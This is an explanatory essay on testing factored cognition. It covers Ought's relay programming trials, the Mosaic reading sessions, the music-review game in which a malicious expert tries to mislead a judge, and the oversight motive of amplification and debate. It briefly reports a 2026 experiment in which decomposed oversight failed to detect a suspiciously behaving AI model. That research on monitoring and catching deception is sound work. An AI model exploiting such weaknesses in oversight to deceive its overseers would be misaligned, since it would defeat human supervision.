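# Testing Factored Cognition: Incremental Component Tests and End-to-End Trials

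## What are the two ways to test factored cognition?

Factored cognition is the proposal that people or machines can solve hard cognitive problems by splitting them into small, self-contained pieces and giving each piece to a worker who sees little of the whole. A cognitive task is one whose product is information, such as the answer to a question, the analysis of a dataset, or the summary of a story. The non-profit research group Ought ran experiments on the idea with human participants between 2018 and 2020, and other researchers have since tried versions of it with language models. Researchers can either test one part of the process at a time or run the whole process on a whole task and check the final answer.

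### How the work is divided

The process starts with a root question. Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* uses the example of someone choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses. Their subquestions could be which factors matter, how the two options compare on them, and what to decide given the comparison. The question about factors is still hard, so the worker who receives it asks which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss and which factors the most recent clinical trial mentions. These questions are easier because anyone can answer them by reading. Each worker combines the answers to their subquestions and passes the result to whoever asked, until the person who asked the root question can decide.

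The questions form a decomposition tree, with the root at the top and the directly answerable questions, called leaves, at the bottom. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes the work at every point of such a tree with two operations. A worker can either decompose a task, which means asking for responses to simpler tasks, or respond to it. The paper also calls responding "composing" when the worker has subanswers to draw on.

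The scheme is unusual because its workers are isolated. Engineers who design a battery for an electric car know they are working on a car, but *factored* workers don't see the larger task. *solving math problems by relay*, an account of a 2018 programming experiment, counts a piece of a hard physics problem as self-contained only if someone who has never seen the whole problem could solve that piece, without even needing to know that the subject is physics. Isolation lets a group handle material too large for any member to read. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a question about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. A person may be able to split that question into smaller ones without reading the document, and the resulting questions may depend on shorter and shorter passages, down to single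 facts.

The factored cognition hypothesis, as Ought loosely states it, is that people can recursively split any cognitive task into self-contained subtasks of about ten minutes each. The splitting is recursive in that a worker whose subtask is still too big may split it again.

Some tasks can clearly be split into steps that workers can do without understanding the whole task. One problem that Christiano and colleagues used concerns a permutation σ, a rule that sends each item in a list to an item in the same list. The notation σᵏ(x) means the result of applying σ to the item x k times. To find σ²ᵏ(x), a worker asks for y = σᵏ(x), then asks for σᵏ(y). If the number of applications is odd, the worker applies σ once more at the end. Each layer of questions halves the number of applications, rounding down, so five layers reduce 63 applications to one.

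The doubtful cases are tasks that people normally spend weeks or months preparing for. An exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook is hard for even a clever newcomer with ten minutes, because it draws on concepts and habits that readers develop in the earlier chapters. A tree of newcomers would have to build up that knowledge in writing, and it is far from obvious how they could. Wu and colleagues called it an open question how far natural tasks decompose at all. Five years later, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists as an open question which tasks can be usefully decomposed.

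Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, care about the answer because they expect to supervise systems that know more than their judges. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes this problem, scalable oversight, as whether an overseer with substantially fewer resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system. One proposed solution is amplification. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, a person H answers a question by putting subquestions to copies of an AI system X and combining the replies. The person and the copies together, written Amplifyᴴ(X), should do a little better than X alone, so the researchers train X to predict the combination's answer, then repeat the process with the improved X. If all goes well, X comes to approximate an exponentially large team of copies of H. Nobody has to write down what a good answer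 is, because that is implicit in how the person splits questions and combines replies, but the person has to be able to do both. Christiano and colleagues point out that amplification can work under a weaker assumption than the loose hypothesis. If ten copies working together do 10 per cent better than one, X already has something to learn from. A commenter on *solving math problems by relay* notes that the hypothesis concerns capability, meaning whether a system of many small contributions could compete with systems trained in other ways. Whether amplification keeps the system aligned is a separate question, which cannot be settled by showing that a tree answers correctly.

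A group can divide the work of producing an answer (factored generation) or the work of judging an answer that someone else produced (factored evaluation). Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives an example in which a participant in factored generation lists all the nouns in a sentence, while a participant in factored evaluation chooses the better of two candidate answers, "dog" and "cat". Judging is often easier, just as checking a finished Sudoku is easier than solving it. Factored evaluation also fits the oversight problem closely, because it sets no limit on how much the experts know, and researchers can use a judge's choice between two answers as the reward when they train a model.

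### Component tests and end-to-end tests

A component test is an experiment on one part of this process, in which the experimenter supplies the other parts or leaves them out. An end-to-end test runs the whole process on a whole task and scores the final answer.

Ought's reading-comprehension work gives a convenient example. The root question is what the author of a music review thinks of the album, and no worker may read more than 650 characters, so nobody in the tree ever sees the full review. Outside the tree, someone who has read all of it provides the correct answer. Applied to factored generation, that material yields at least these tests:

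| Test | What the worker receives | What the worker produces | How the experimenter scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component: writing subquestions | The root question | A set of subquestions | The full reader judges whether correct answers to them would settle the root question |
| Component: answering from an extract | One subquestion and a passage of up to 650 characters | A short answer | Comparison with the full reader's answer to the same subquestion |
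| Component: combining | The root question and correct answers to its subquestions | An answer to the root question | Comparison with the full reader's answer |
| End-to-end | Only what other workers in the tree pass on, and short extracts | An answer to the root question, by way of the whole tree | Comparison with the full reader's answer |

The list of components depends on how well the experimenter understands the process. In the second row, for example, somebody has to choose the passage. If the experimenter always gives the worker a relevant one, the test doesn't measure whether workers can find it themselves. In an end-to-end test, workers have to find the passage even if nobody thought to list that as a component.

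Both kinds of test also apply to factored evaluation, though the tasks differ. In Ought's version, an honest expert and an expert trying to get a wrong answer accepted read the review and offer rival answers. A judge under the 650-character limit may ask up to six questions. Each question again draws two rival answers, and a new judge chooses between them by the same procedure. The end-to-end test measures whether the judge at the root picks the honest expert's answer. A component test could give one judge from the middle of the tree a pair of rival answers, along with honest replies to the follow-up questions, and record the judge's choice.

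A component test can be worth running even if it leaves out a lot, as the experiments of Christiano and colleagues show. They tested whether a model could learn stably from a training signal that shifts as the model improves. They used five algorithmic problems, including the permutation problem, and replaced the human H with a hand-coded program that split each question correctly. The model learned all five, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained directly on the correct answers. This was good evidence about the learning half of amplification but no evidence about the other half, since, as they acknowledge, the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

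### The ground between them

Most experiments worth running fall somewhere between a single step and a whole tree. The smallest step up from a component test is a single-layer tree, in which one worker writes subquestions, others answer them directly, and the first worker combines the answers. This requires all the operations to fit together, but only once. A researcher can also start a deep tree and complete only part of it. In one version Ought tried, the two experts agreed to follow just one path down the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. Alternatively, a fully informed participant, called an oracle, can answer some subquestions so that nobody has to run the branches below them.

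Tests of factored cognition vary in how much of the process they cover, as well as in depth. In a film-review experiment by Ought (2020), experts who had read a whole review built small trees of claims, subclaims and supporting quotations, and each judge saw a single step. At depth zero the judge saw a bare claim, at depth one a claim with quotations, and at depth two there were subclaims in between. Ought then combined the separate verdicts into a verdict on the root claim and scored that. Although the score was for a final answer, the experiment sits nearer the middle of the scale between component and end-to-end tests than its scoring suggests, because it tested all of the judging but none of the decomposition. A test with a single-layer tree would be shallower but more complete in this respect if ordinary workers also wrote the subquestions.

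Researchers can move along the scale within one project. Wu and colleagues trained a model to summarise novels by cutting the text into chunks, summarising each chunk, and then summarising the summaries. At first they worked only on summarising the chunks that feed the first combined summary, typically 10 to 13 of them. When those summaries looked reasonable, they added the task of combining them, which completed a small, one-layer tree. They then moved on to the full tree and found that the model could already handle it. They worked in this order because labellers' time was expensive, and a labeller cannot usefully judge a summary of summaries while the underlying summaries are poor.

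### The initial case for each

The most obvious argument for component tests is speed. A participant can judge one step in minutes, without waiting for anyone else in the tree, so a researcher can quickly change the instructions and try again. By contrast, one of Ought's whole trees ran for over two months without producing an answer at the root.

Component tests also show where a failure lies. In the programming relay, participants each worked on a problem for ten minutes and then handed it on. One of the people behind it later wrote that it was unclear whether the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software had held the groups back. Wu and colleagues note that someone with access to the tree can often trace an isolated fact in a summary back to the original text, and the same record can help to locate an error in an end-to-end test. But one bad step spoils the evidence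 about others. If the worker at the root asks useless subquestions, the tree will fail even if the people below answer them perfectly, and the trial won't show how the root worker would have combined good answers. A component test avoids this by giving each worker sound material, so that a poor result points to the step under test.

The argument for end-to-end tests is that the hypothesis is about whole tasks. Good subquestions matter only if a group of isolated workers can use them to reach an answer that no member could have reached alone in ten minutes, and the direct way to find out is to let the group try.

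Some problems appear only when the components are combined. A component test is easy to interpret because workers receive sound material, but in a real tree their inputs come from other fallible workers. Wu and colleagues trained a model to combine summaries that a different model had written, but in use it had to combine its own, which were unlike anything in its training data. The problem was worse higher in the tree. They did not measure the mismatch systematically, though they generally found that further training on the leaves alone improved the combined summaries one level up. EleutherAI, a research collective, had a simpler problem of this kind in an early language-model trial. Badly formed outputs, such as unbalanced brackets, were almost negligible in shallow problems and became more common as the layers of nesting increased.

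The purpose of a task can also get lost when it is split into subtasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* describes a 2026 experiment in which delegating subtasks helped on factual and reading-comprehension questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks identified what a conversation was about, but not whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously, which was the purpose of the task. Every worker could have scored full marks on a component test of answering. A test of the subquestions might have revealed the problem, but only if the scorer checked whether they still served the original purpose, rather than whether they were clear and relevant to the conversation.

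## What happened when Ought tried whole tasks?

Ought ran three series of end-to-end trials between September 2018 and October 2019. Programmers first tried to solve mathematical puzzles in ten-minute turns. Small groups then tried to answer reading questions by building decomposition trees. Later, a judge had to work out which of two experts was telling the truth about a text the judge could not read in full. Most of the puzzles and reading questions went unsolved, and when Ought changed course, the judging trials had not shown that the method worked reliably.

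Ought's early trials were small. Its *Progress update* (2018) reports about 100 participant-hours of experiments in the second half of that year, split evenly between the programming and the reading. Ought called this work exploratory because the trials were meant to improve its tools, strategies and choice of questions, and would not provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

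### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ben Goldhaber ran the programming trials, called Relay, from September to November 2018. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that require some insight and a working program. One of the simpler problems is to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player saw only the puzzle and had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code in an online editor. The next player took over the document and the code. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website checks automatically.

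The Relay software did not impose a tree of questions, because Ought wanted to see how people would divide a problem without one. Every player could see the root problem and everything earlier players had left. Only the time limit gave them a reason to divide the work. A complex puzzle can take ten minutes just to read, so Goldhaber and his co-author Owain Evans expected that most players would not have time to both understand it and contribute, and would have to work on small tasks that earlier players had prepared.

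The two published accounts differ slightly on the scale. *solving math problems by relay* reports 103 volunteers and 48 hours of work, while Ought's December 2018 update reports 98 users and about 47 hours. In both accounts, players started 40 puzzles and solved four.

The total divided by the four successes is about 12 hours per solved puzzle, whereas one of the players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. This comparison understates Relay's efficiency because the total includes time spent on the 36 unsolved puzzles. Many of those relays stopped early and might have succeeded with more turns. Goldhaber and Evans did not run a rigorous comparison with solo programmers, and they concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient on this kind of problem.

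The total time allowed was a serious limitation. Players made 281 attempts, or about seven per puzzle, but 15 of the 40 puzzles got at most four. Players spent no more than 40 minutes on each of those 15, and a programmer working alone could easily have failed in the same time.

The relays that Goldhaber and Evans describe in detail ended in very different ways:

| Puzzle | Length of the relay | Result |
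|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 attempts | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 contributors | Significant progress, but no correct answer |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 attempts | An answer that was wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 players | Substantial progress, but no correct answer |

Project Euler checks answers automatically, so the final score is reliable, but a nearly finished puzzle gets no credit. A Scoop of Blancmange therefore counts as a failure, just like a puzzle that one player opened and abandoned.

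In the longest relay, 41 players worked on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers and failed to solve it. They had to count the numbers below a very large limit that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program recorded which digits a number had already used, but one line wrongly set the entry for the number's first digit to "False". The bug was still there when the last player finished, after nearly seven hours of work if every player used the full ten minutes. Goldhaber and Evans thought that the bug probably contributed to the failure, and that the program was too large and complex for players to find it in ten minutes.

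One player explained in a comment on *solving math problems by relay* that debugging is hard to hand over because finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code. By contrast, on a puzzle about prime numbers, the same player saw that the program needed a fast test for primes and could write one in ten minutes without understanding the rest. These cases are the closest Relay came to evidence about decomposition itself, since they suggest that only some parts of programming make good self-contained tasks.

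But even the bug has more than one explanation. Ought listed writing tests for the correctness of subproblems among the habits that seemed to help players. A test of the digit record might have exposed the faulty line early on. If so, the players' strategy was at fault, and the task could have been divided after all. A lone programmer can also overlook such a line for a long time, but nobody gave the same code to a solo programmer for comparison.

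Players' skill at Project Euler problems was another confound. It varied widely, and Ought acknowledged that some players could not have solved the problems under any conditions, which made it harder to attribute failures to decomposition. The obvious remedy was to have the same people, or people of similar ability, try the puzzles alone.

Players also had to learn how to take part in a relay. The group did better if each person made a small contribution and left things in good order for the next, but people usually needed several attempts to learn to do this. About 100 users made 281 attempts, an average of fewer than three each. A smaller number of players did much of the work, so many of the others probably never got past the learning stage. Players were also working with strangers and could not be sure that the others' code was correct.

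Poor notes wasted much of the players' limited time. The player who wrote the prime test sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases spent the whole turn reading. On another puzzle, later players spent some of their turns tidying the notes and working out what to do next. A commenter suggested reserving every few turns for organising information, and at least one group had already come up with something similar during play. Goldhaber and Evans did not compare relays with and without such a rule. By the end of 2018, Ought had begun running Relay with small teams to deal with inexperience and mistrust.

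### Reading questions in 90-second pieces

The reading trials came closer to factored cognition as Ought defined it. They used Mosaic, a web application in which each participant sees one workspace at a time and can answer the question in it or ask subquestions. Ought held seven one-hour sessions in November and December 2018, with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. All but the last session had a time limit, generally 90 seconds per workspace.

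Participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought reported that a question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours with factored cognition, or at least twelve times as long. The sessions lasted only an hour, including time for discussing strategies and giving feedback. In the second session, the group worked on five questions, which would have averaged only two participant-hours each even if ten people had attended and worked for the full hour.

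Some of this overhead comes with any division of labour. Someone reading alone remembers the passage while thinking about the question. In a tree, each worker has to read a new question, find out what it refers to, and write an answer that makes sense to someone who has seen different material. The worker who asked may also have to wait for several answers and then recall why they wanted them.

The participants' general ability is a less likely explanation here than it was in Relay, since people who work at AI research organisations can presumably answer SAT reading questions on their own. They lacked practice in decomposition, and Ought had already learned from internal trials that it needed a mostly stable group whose members could build up that skill. The participants collected strategies in a shared document and proposed norms for working together, but they had not settled on any that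 everyone followed. For example, each workspace had a time budget, and a worker could pass some of it on with a subquestion, but it was unresolved whether people should try to use all the time available to their part of the tree or return what they couldn't use well. If participants follow different policies, some branches may run short of time while others waste it.

The 90-second limit may have caused some of the failure. It was far tighter than the roughly ten minutes per subtask in Ought's loose statement of the hypothesis, and Ought thought the frantic pace might have made the problem harder than necessary. Ought became more optimistic about limiting text instead, for example by letting a workspace take in and send out at most 400 characters. Workers would still be unable to see the whole task, but they would have time to think about their part.

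If Ought had raised the limit to ten minutes on these questions, the first worker would often have finished alone, leaving nothing to decompose, because one person can answer an SAT question in that time. A whole-task trial needs a task that is too big for one worker under the rules. The experimenter can choose a harder task, which needs a larger tree and more hours of work, or restrict the workers more tightly, which may cause difficulties that have little to do with decomposition. Ought restricted the workers in the Mosaic sessions, and the trees were still too slow to finish.

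Lack of time is the best supported of the possible causes. Ought believed that participants could have solved many or all of the questions with more time, and was confident that they could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably after some more iteration. These were forecasts, and participants completed too few trees to show how often a completed tree would give the right answer, or whether longer sessions would mainly have produced larger trees.

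Even reliable success on the SAT would not have tested the hardest cases. A reading passage contains most of what a reader needs to answer the question, whereas the textbook exercise described earlier depends on concepts that a newcomer would first have to learn. Ought thought its experiments had probably not yet reached "the hard core of factored cognition". At the end of 2018, it tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

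### Why Ought moved from answering to judging

In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation, which the reading trials had used, to factored evaluation. Ought gave four reasons for the change.

If experts can already produce good answers, there is little point in reproducing their work through a laborious tree. The experts might be people or machine-learning systems trained directly on whole tasks. Ought wanted to use what such systems could already do, as long as it could judge the quality of their output. Factored evaluation allows this because it uses the tree only to judge the answers.

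Judging an answer is also often easier than producing one, as in the Sudoku example given earlier, but someone with very little information may still judge badly.

A more practical reason was that any interesting task seemed to require an extremely large tree if participants had to generate the answer. Ought could shrink the tree by having oracles answer most subquestions directly and leaving only the most difficult branches for ordinary workers, but someone would have to choose those branches. A demanding way to choose them is to appoint an adversary who wins by finding a branch where decomposition fails. The experiment would then have one person defending an answer, another attacking it, and workers settling the dispute, which is close to factored evaluation.

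The remaining reason is that, in training, factored generation gives a model good answers to imitate but no way to compare imperfect imitations. Suppose a human tree lists the nouns in a sentence as "dog", "cat" and "garden". One model leaves out "garden", while another gives all three nouns but adds the verb "runs". The human list does not determine which mistake is worse, so the trainer needs another measure of how far each output falls short. A judge supplies that measure by comparing the two outputs, and the trainer can use the judgment as a reward.

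Only the reason about tree size came directly from Ought's trials. It was also a reason to hope that evaluation would be quicker to test, but the trees in the next series grew very large too.

### The music-review game

The new experiments imitated a weak judge supervising experts who know more. Ought created this difference in knowledge by having the experts read a text that the judge could not. In its June 2019 talk, Ought used a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice. One expert claims that the project could have worked, and the other claims that it could not. The judge, who has never heard of the project, asks for the best argument that the first answer is better than the second, and then asks how strong that argument is. A new judge receives this last question, along with the two experts'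 rival answers to it, and may ask further questions. Eventually a judge reaches a question simple enough to settle from the information on the screen.

Ought's standard version used album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. As described earlier, the participants were a judge limited to 650 characters and six questions, an honest expert, and a malicious expert. The experts could not misquote the review or lie about where a quotation appeared, but they could make any other claim about it, so the judge could trust only the quotations without further checking.

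The malicious expert matters because factored evaluation is supposed to make honesty the best policy for an expert who cares only about winning. To establish this, Ought had to show that judges consistently chose the honest answer even against a very strong opponent. But human players may not think of the most effective deception, so Ought gave the malicious expert many advantages that the honest one lacked, as Rohin Shah explains in the Alignment Newsletter. This makes a win for the honest expert more impressive, but a loss is harder to interpret, because the advantages may have been greater than a realistic opponent would have.

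The game ran on a much larger scale than the 2018 trials. Ought recruited paid contractors and wanted them to take part for at least a few months, since players needed time to build skill. By October 2019, more than 60 people were working a total of more than 150 hours a week on the experiments, which was more participant time in a week than Relay and Mosaic combined had used in the second half of 2018. Inexperience and short sessions are therefore less convincing as complete explanations for what went wrong.

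In October 2019, Ought reported that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably on these texts. It did not report how often judges picked the honest expert, so there is no success rate to compare with the four solved puzzles in Relay. It reported three problems: trees grew too large, players made avoidable mistakes, and good strategies did not emerge from play.

In the most extreme case, a tree ran for more than two months without producing an answer at the root. Its 22 participants worked on 195 assignments and asked 42 subquestions, which is about four and a half assignments per question, counting the root. Even a small tree requires a lot of work because each question needs two experts to answer it and a judge to choose between them, and a judge who asks something has to come back when the reply is ready.

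The rules allowed trees to become far larger than this. If a judge asks all six questions, and the judge of each of those asks six more, there are 6 + 36 = 42 subquestions. A third full layer would bring the total to 258, and a fourth to 1,554. The unfinished tree may not have had this regular shape, but a tree can reach its size in only a few layers.

Two months is a poor measure of how much work the tree needed. Players took turns and could log in at any time of day, so much of the delay may have been waiting. The 195 assignments come to roughly three a day, which is few for a pool of more than 60 people. Better scheduling might have finished the tree sooner, but it would not have reduced the number of questions. The tree's size also doesn't show whether the root question needed that many subquestions or the judges asked questions that did little to settle it. Ought responded with the single-path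 version of the game mentioned earlier, which it called Most Interesting Branch.

Avoidable mistakes were another problem. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or accidentally select the wrong answer, and Shah notes that malicious experts sometimes won for this reason. Such a win is very weak evidence about whether honesty is the best policy under the rules, but from the final result alone it can look exactly like a win by clever deception. To prevent these wins, Ought began looking into ensembling, in this case giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote.

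The failure to find good strategies was the most important of the three. Ought had expected that, with set rules and feedback, players would gradually learn which questions to ask in which situations. Players developed some interesting tactics, but many were too specific to the rules of the game and to Pitchfork reviews. Ought wanted strategies that might also help a judge with open-ended questions on other subjects.

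Players and researchers proposed several strategies to help judges choose between answers. In Claim Validation, the judge splits each answer into separate claims and asks the experts for evidence for each one. In Malicious Credences, the judge asks both experts how probable it is that each answer is the better one, and which parts of the answers are likely to mislead. Paul Christiano, who devised the amplification proposal, and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested that the judge always begin by asking what procedure to use for choosing between the answers, and then follow it. But the malicious expert can also propose a procedure, so the judge first has to resolve a dispute over which procedure to use. In Factored Justification, the experts start by writing a complete argument for each answer in a standard format, and the judges check it. Ought thought all of these strategies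 were promising, but none was sufficient on its own.

Ought's explanation was that strategies are difficult to devise, for its own staff as well as for the players. It concluded that a few people needed to work on the problem for concentrated periods, and that a background in probability and logic would help. The slow trees probably made the problem worse, because a judge learns whether a line of questioning worked by seeing how the dispute ends, and gets no such feedback from a tree that never finishes.

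The game therefore gave fairly good evidence that casual play is a poor way to discover strategies, but it could not show whether a good strategy exists. If a judge with a weak strategy picks the wrong expert, better questions might have led the judge to the right one, or the 650-character limit might have made the dispute impossible to settle. To distinguish these explanations, Ought would have needed a strategy it had independent reason to trust and judges who would reliably follow it.

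Frequent changes to the experiments also limited what Ought could conclude from them. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's co-founder, wrote after the switch to evaluation that the experiments had so far been meant to get good feedback on the set-up rather than to gather data about the underlying question, and that they had been changing a lot from week to week. He thought it would have been a mistake to stop refining them and scale up any earlier. This was a reasonable way to avoid spending thousands of hours on a bad design, but it meant that results from different weeks came from different experiments and could not simply be combined. Shah thought the October 2019 results showed distinct progress, but that the work was still too exploratory to support any big conclusions.

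Ought then made its staff, instead of the players, responsible for devising strategies. The staff would test how well people could carry them out, starting with single-layer trees. The film-review experiment described earlier came next, and Ought published it in January 2020.

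## What did building software before experimenting cost?

Ought ran its whole-task trials on its own web apps, which it began writing before any group had tried to solve a problem together. It chose this order deliberately. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that gave Ought $525,000, reported that Ought planned to start with conceptual research and prototypes and expected to do more empirical work later. By July 2018, Ought had two prototypes and had run only informal experiments with one user at a time. The clearest drawback was that Ought spent months without finding out how people cope when they actually can't see each other's work. Some of the software later proved necessary, but mostly for trials more ambitious than the simplest one Ought could have run.

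### What Ought built

| Tool | When Ought built it | What it did | Group trials that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | First version in early to mid 2018, group features later that year | Web app for building trees of questions and answers | Reading sessions of late 2018, evaluation games of 2019 |
| Patchwork | Early to mid 2018 | Command-line prototype that stored human actions and reused them | None in 2018 |
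| Affable | Second half of 2018 | Successor to Patchwork | None in 2018 |
| Relay | Second half of 2018 | Timer and dashboard around a shared document and a code editor | Programming relays |
| Mosaic2 | Still under development in October 2019 | Configurable web app for several kinds of question-and-answer experiment | At most the evaluation trials of late 2019 |

Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber built the first version of Mosaic. Users could create and edit a tree of questions, and could refer to a piece of text by a pointer, a link that readers open only if they need the text. But the app could not divide work among several people.

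Ben Weinstein-Raun built Patchwork to be a better foundation for the next version of Mosaic. It showed the user one question at a time, with a scratchpad and any subquestions asked so far. The user could ask a subquestion, edit the scratchpad, open a pointer, or reply. For example, to find out whether a list was sorted, the user could ask whether the first two items were in order and then whether the rest of the list was sorted. Patchwork stored each action and repeated it automatically when exactly the same screen came up again. This method, called cache-based automation, assumes that a person shown the same screen will always do the same thing.

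The assumption is convenient for sorted lists, where identical screens come up often. It would probably have saved little work in the reading trials, because two workers asking about a passage will rarely use the same words. Showing workers how much time they have left makes matches rarer still, because otherwise identical screens can show different times. In the documentation for Ought's *Patchwork*, the developers suggested rounding the displayed budget to the nearest power of ten so that more screens would match. They also called the program's handling of several users "hacky" and doubted that it would work in a real multi-user app.

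Derek Elkins then wrote Affable, which could export the stored actions as readable code. He tested it on the lambda calculus, a small formal language that can express any computation. Ought reported that after he had worked through two short expressions by answering questions, the program could evaluate every other expression without further human help. The result is impressive because it shows that a finite amount of human input can automate an unlimited amount of computation. But it is not evidence about whether people can think of useful subquestions about a passage they haven't read, which the group trials had to test.

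### The July 2018 self-assessment

In its July 2018 update, Ought wrote that it should perhaps have worked out the concepts in a command-line program before building a graphical app like Mosaic. It expected to rewrite large parts of Mosaic once it understood the foundations better. It said that in future it would do more conceptual work before building, perhaps with throwaway code.

Ought also thought it should already have run basic multi-user experiments. It could have run them with the existing version of Mosaic by having a human manager hand out the tasks. In the single-user experiments, one person wrote the subquestions, answered them and combined the answers, so that person could remember the whole problem at every step. By using a group with a manager, Ought could learn with little effort how much harder the work becomes when nobody can remember the whole problem. It planned to run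 such experiments with about five participants within two months.

The first criticism implies that Ought should have thought longer before building Mosaic, and the second that it should have used Mosaic sooner, even though the app was unfinished. Ought accepted both but still planned to delay extensive experiments until it had a web app with cache-based automation. It dropped that condition within months. By December, it was running group sessions on Mosaic without automation, reasoning that this let it gather evidence while work on the foundations continued.

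### Why a human manager was not enough

Ought had planned for a human manager to schedule the work, but scheduling by hand proved harder than expected. Ought (2018) reported that an automated scheduler allowed it to run multi-user experiments. The web developer Zak Miller added the scheduler to Mosaic in the second half of 2018. It kept two people from working on the same question at once, spread the work evenly over the root questions, and made sure subquestions were answered before the worker who needed the answers continued.

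A manager would probably struggle to assign tasks by hand in most of the reading sessions, which had 7 to 10 participants and 90 seconds per workspace. Somebody would need a new task every 9 to 13 seconds, and each time the manager would have to find a question that nobody else was working on and check that its subquestions were finished. With five participants and ten minutes each, someone would need a new task only every two minutes. A manager could probably keep up with that, especially in a tree with a single layer. The scheduler was therefore needed partly because of the choice of a deep tree and very short turns.

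The early version of Mosaic was less of a waste than Ought had feared in July. Miller extended and restyled it, and it supported the sessions of late 2018 and the games of 2019. Ought eventually started on a replacement, but for a different reason than it had predicted. Ought explained in October 2019 that Mosaic had been designed for factored generation and was a poor fit once the experiments moved to factored evaluation. More thought about pointers and automation in early 2018 would probably not have prevented this, because Ought changed direction partly as a result of running trials.

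Ought also learned from the trials which features it needed. Almost all of the improvements to Mosaic in the second half of 2018 came from participants' suggestions, and the notes from the seven Mosaic sessions contained many more that Ought had not yet implemented. For example, the value of limiting how many characters a worker could read or write became clear in use, after time limits had made the sessions frantic. Earlier trials with a rough tool would have produced at least some of this advice before Ought had built so much of the app.

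Relay needed far less software. Ben Goldhaber's app consisted of a dashboard, where players chose a puzzle, and a page that enforced the time limit and displayed the tools for that puzzle. It used existing tools, with Google Docs for the notes and an online editor for the code. Ought could swap in a spreadsheet or an outlining program for another type of question. Even so, Relay accounted for about half of the participant-hours in the second half of 2018.

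Relay took less work to build partly because its experiment was looser. Only one person works on a puzzle at a time in a relay, so the app had no unfinished subquestions to track. It also didn't have to hide anything, since every player could see the original puzzle. Mosaic had to keep workers isolated, which was harder but made its experiments closer to the hypothesis. The comparison supports borrowing ordinary tools where possible, but doesn't show that Ought could have run the same tree experiments on Relay.

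### Predicting Slow Judgments

Ought also invested heavily in *Predicting Slow Judgments* before it knew whether the experiment would be informative. In this joint project with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the researchers wanted to train a model to predict what a person would conclude after careful thought or research. Examples of these slow judgments are expensive, so they planned to combine a small number of them with many quick guesses.

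*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting dataset of about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, which the team collected with ThinkAgain, a web app it built. In one task, people estimated the probability that a numerical comparison was true, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a first answer within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and then had three more minutes for a final answer. In the other task, people judged the truth of political statements and could do research online, with a longer schedule of 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

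The models had to predict people's final answers. The researchers scored them by mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual probabilities, so lower is better. On the numerical questions, always predicting 50 per cent scored 0.138, and the best method scored 0.098. On the political statements, the scores were closer, at 0.137 and 0.123 respectively. The best method pooled everybody's answers to a question and ignored the question's wording and who was answering. The neural networks, which were meant to learn about people and questions, barely improved on always predicting 50 per cent.

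Evans and colleagues blamed the data. The quick and slow judgments differed less than the researchers had hoped, which left little for a model of deliberation to learn. They also could not tell differences in skill from noise. The results were consistent with the best two-thirds of the participants being equally good, and half of the participants had answered no more than about five questions in each task. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for an algorithm to learn from a question's wording whether people would find it hard.

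A small trial could have revealed the first of these problems, since a few dozen people would be enough to show roughly how much answers change with extra time. For the second, the team needed many more answers from each person, so it could have started with a small group answering a hundred questions each. But for the third, the team would have needed a much larger dataset to find out what a model could learn from the wording. The team did run a pilot with paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but had trouble designing payments that rewarded effort without tempting people to look up the answers. It switched to volunteers for the main study.

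Two team members, Ryan Carey and Tom McGrath, also tried to predict the slow judgments themselves. They did about as well as a simple model and found the task very difficult. Ought took this as some evidence that the data held no patterns that a person would easily notice but an algorithm would miss. This check needs no machine learning, and a team could try it on the first few hundred judgments.

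The project took about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time, for what Ought called relatively little scientific gain. It is a less direct example of premature software than Mosaic, because ThinkAgain did what the team had built it to do, but the tasks did not produce the kind of data the project needed. Ought planned to explain a project's goals to new collaborators in more depth, and to hold monthly reviews to decide whether to continue, change course or cancel. It also decided to set the problem aside until it could use data from factored cognition, since lessons from political statements and numerical estimates might not carry over.

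### How long each trial takes

A monthly review is useful only if the past month has produced results. That depends on iteration time, the time from choosing an experiment to having a result that can change the next one. Ought held Mosaic sessions about once a week, but one of its music-review trees was still unfinished after two months.

Suppose a team has three months, or 13 weeks, and runs one trial at a time. The first trial measures the original design's performance, and each later trial tests one change. If a trial takes *t* weeks, the team can finish 13/*t* trials, rounded down, and test one fewer change than it runs trials. For illustration, the last column of the table assumes that each change has an independent one-in-four chance of being an improvement.

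| Time per trial | Trials finished | Changes tested | Chance of finding at least one improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 13 | 12 | 97% |
| Two weeks | 6 | 5 | 76% |
| Four weeks | 3 | 2 | 44% |
| Two months | 1 | 0 | 0% |
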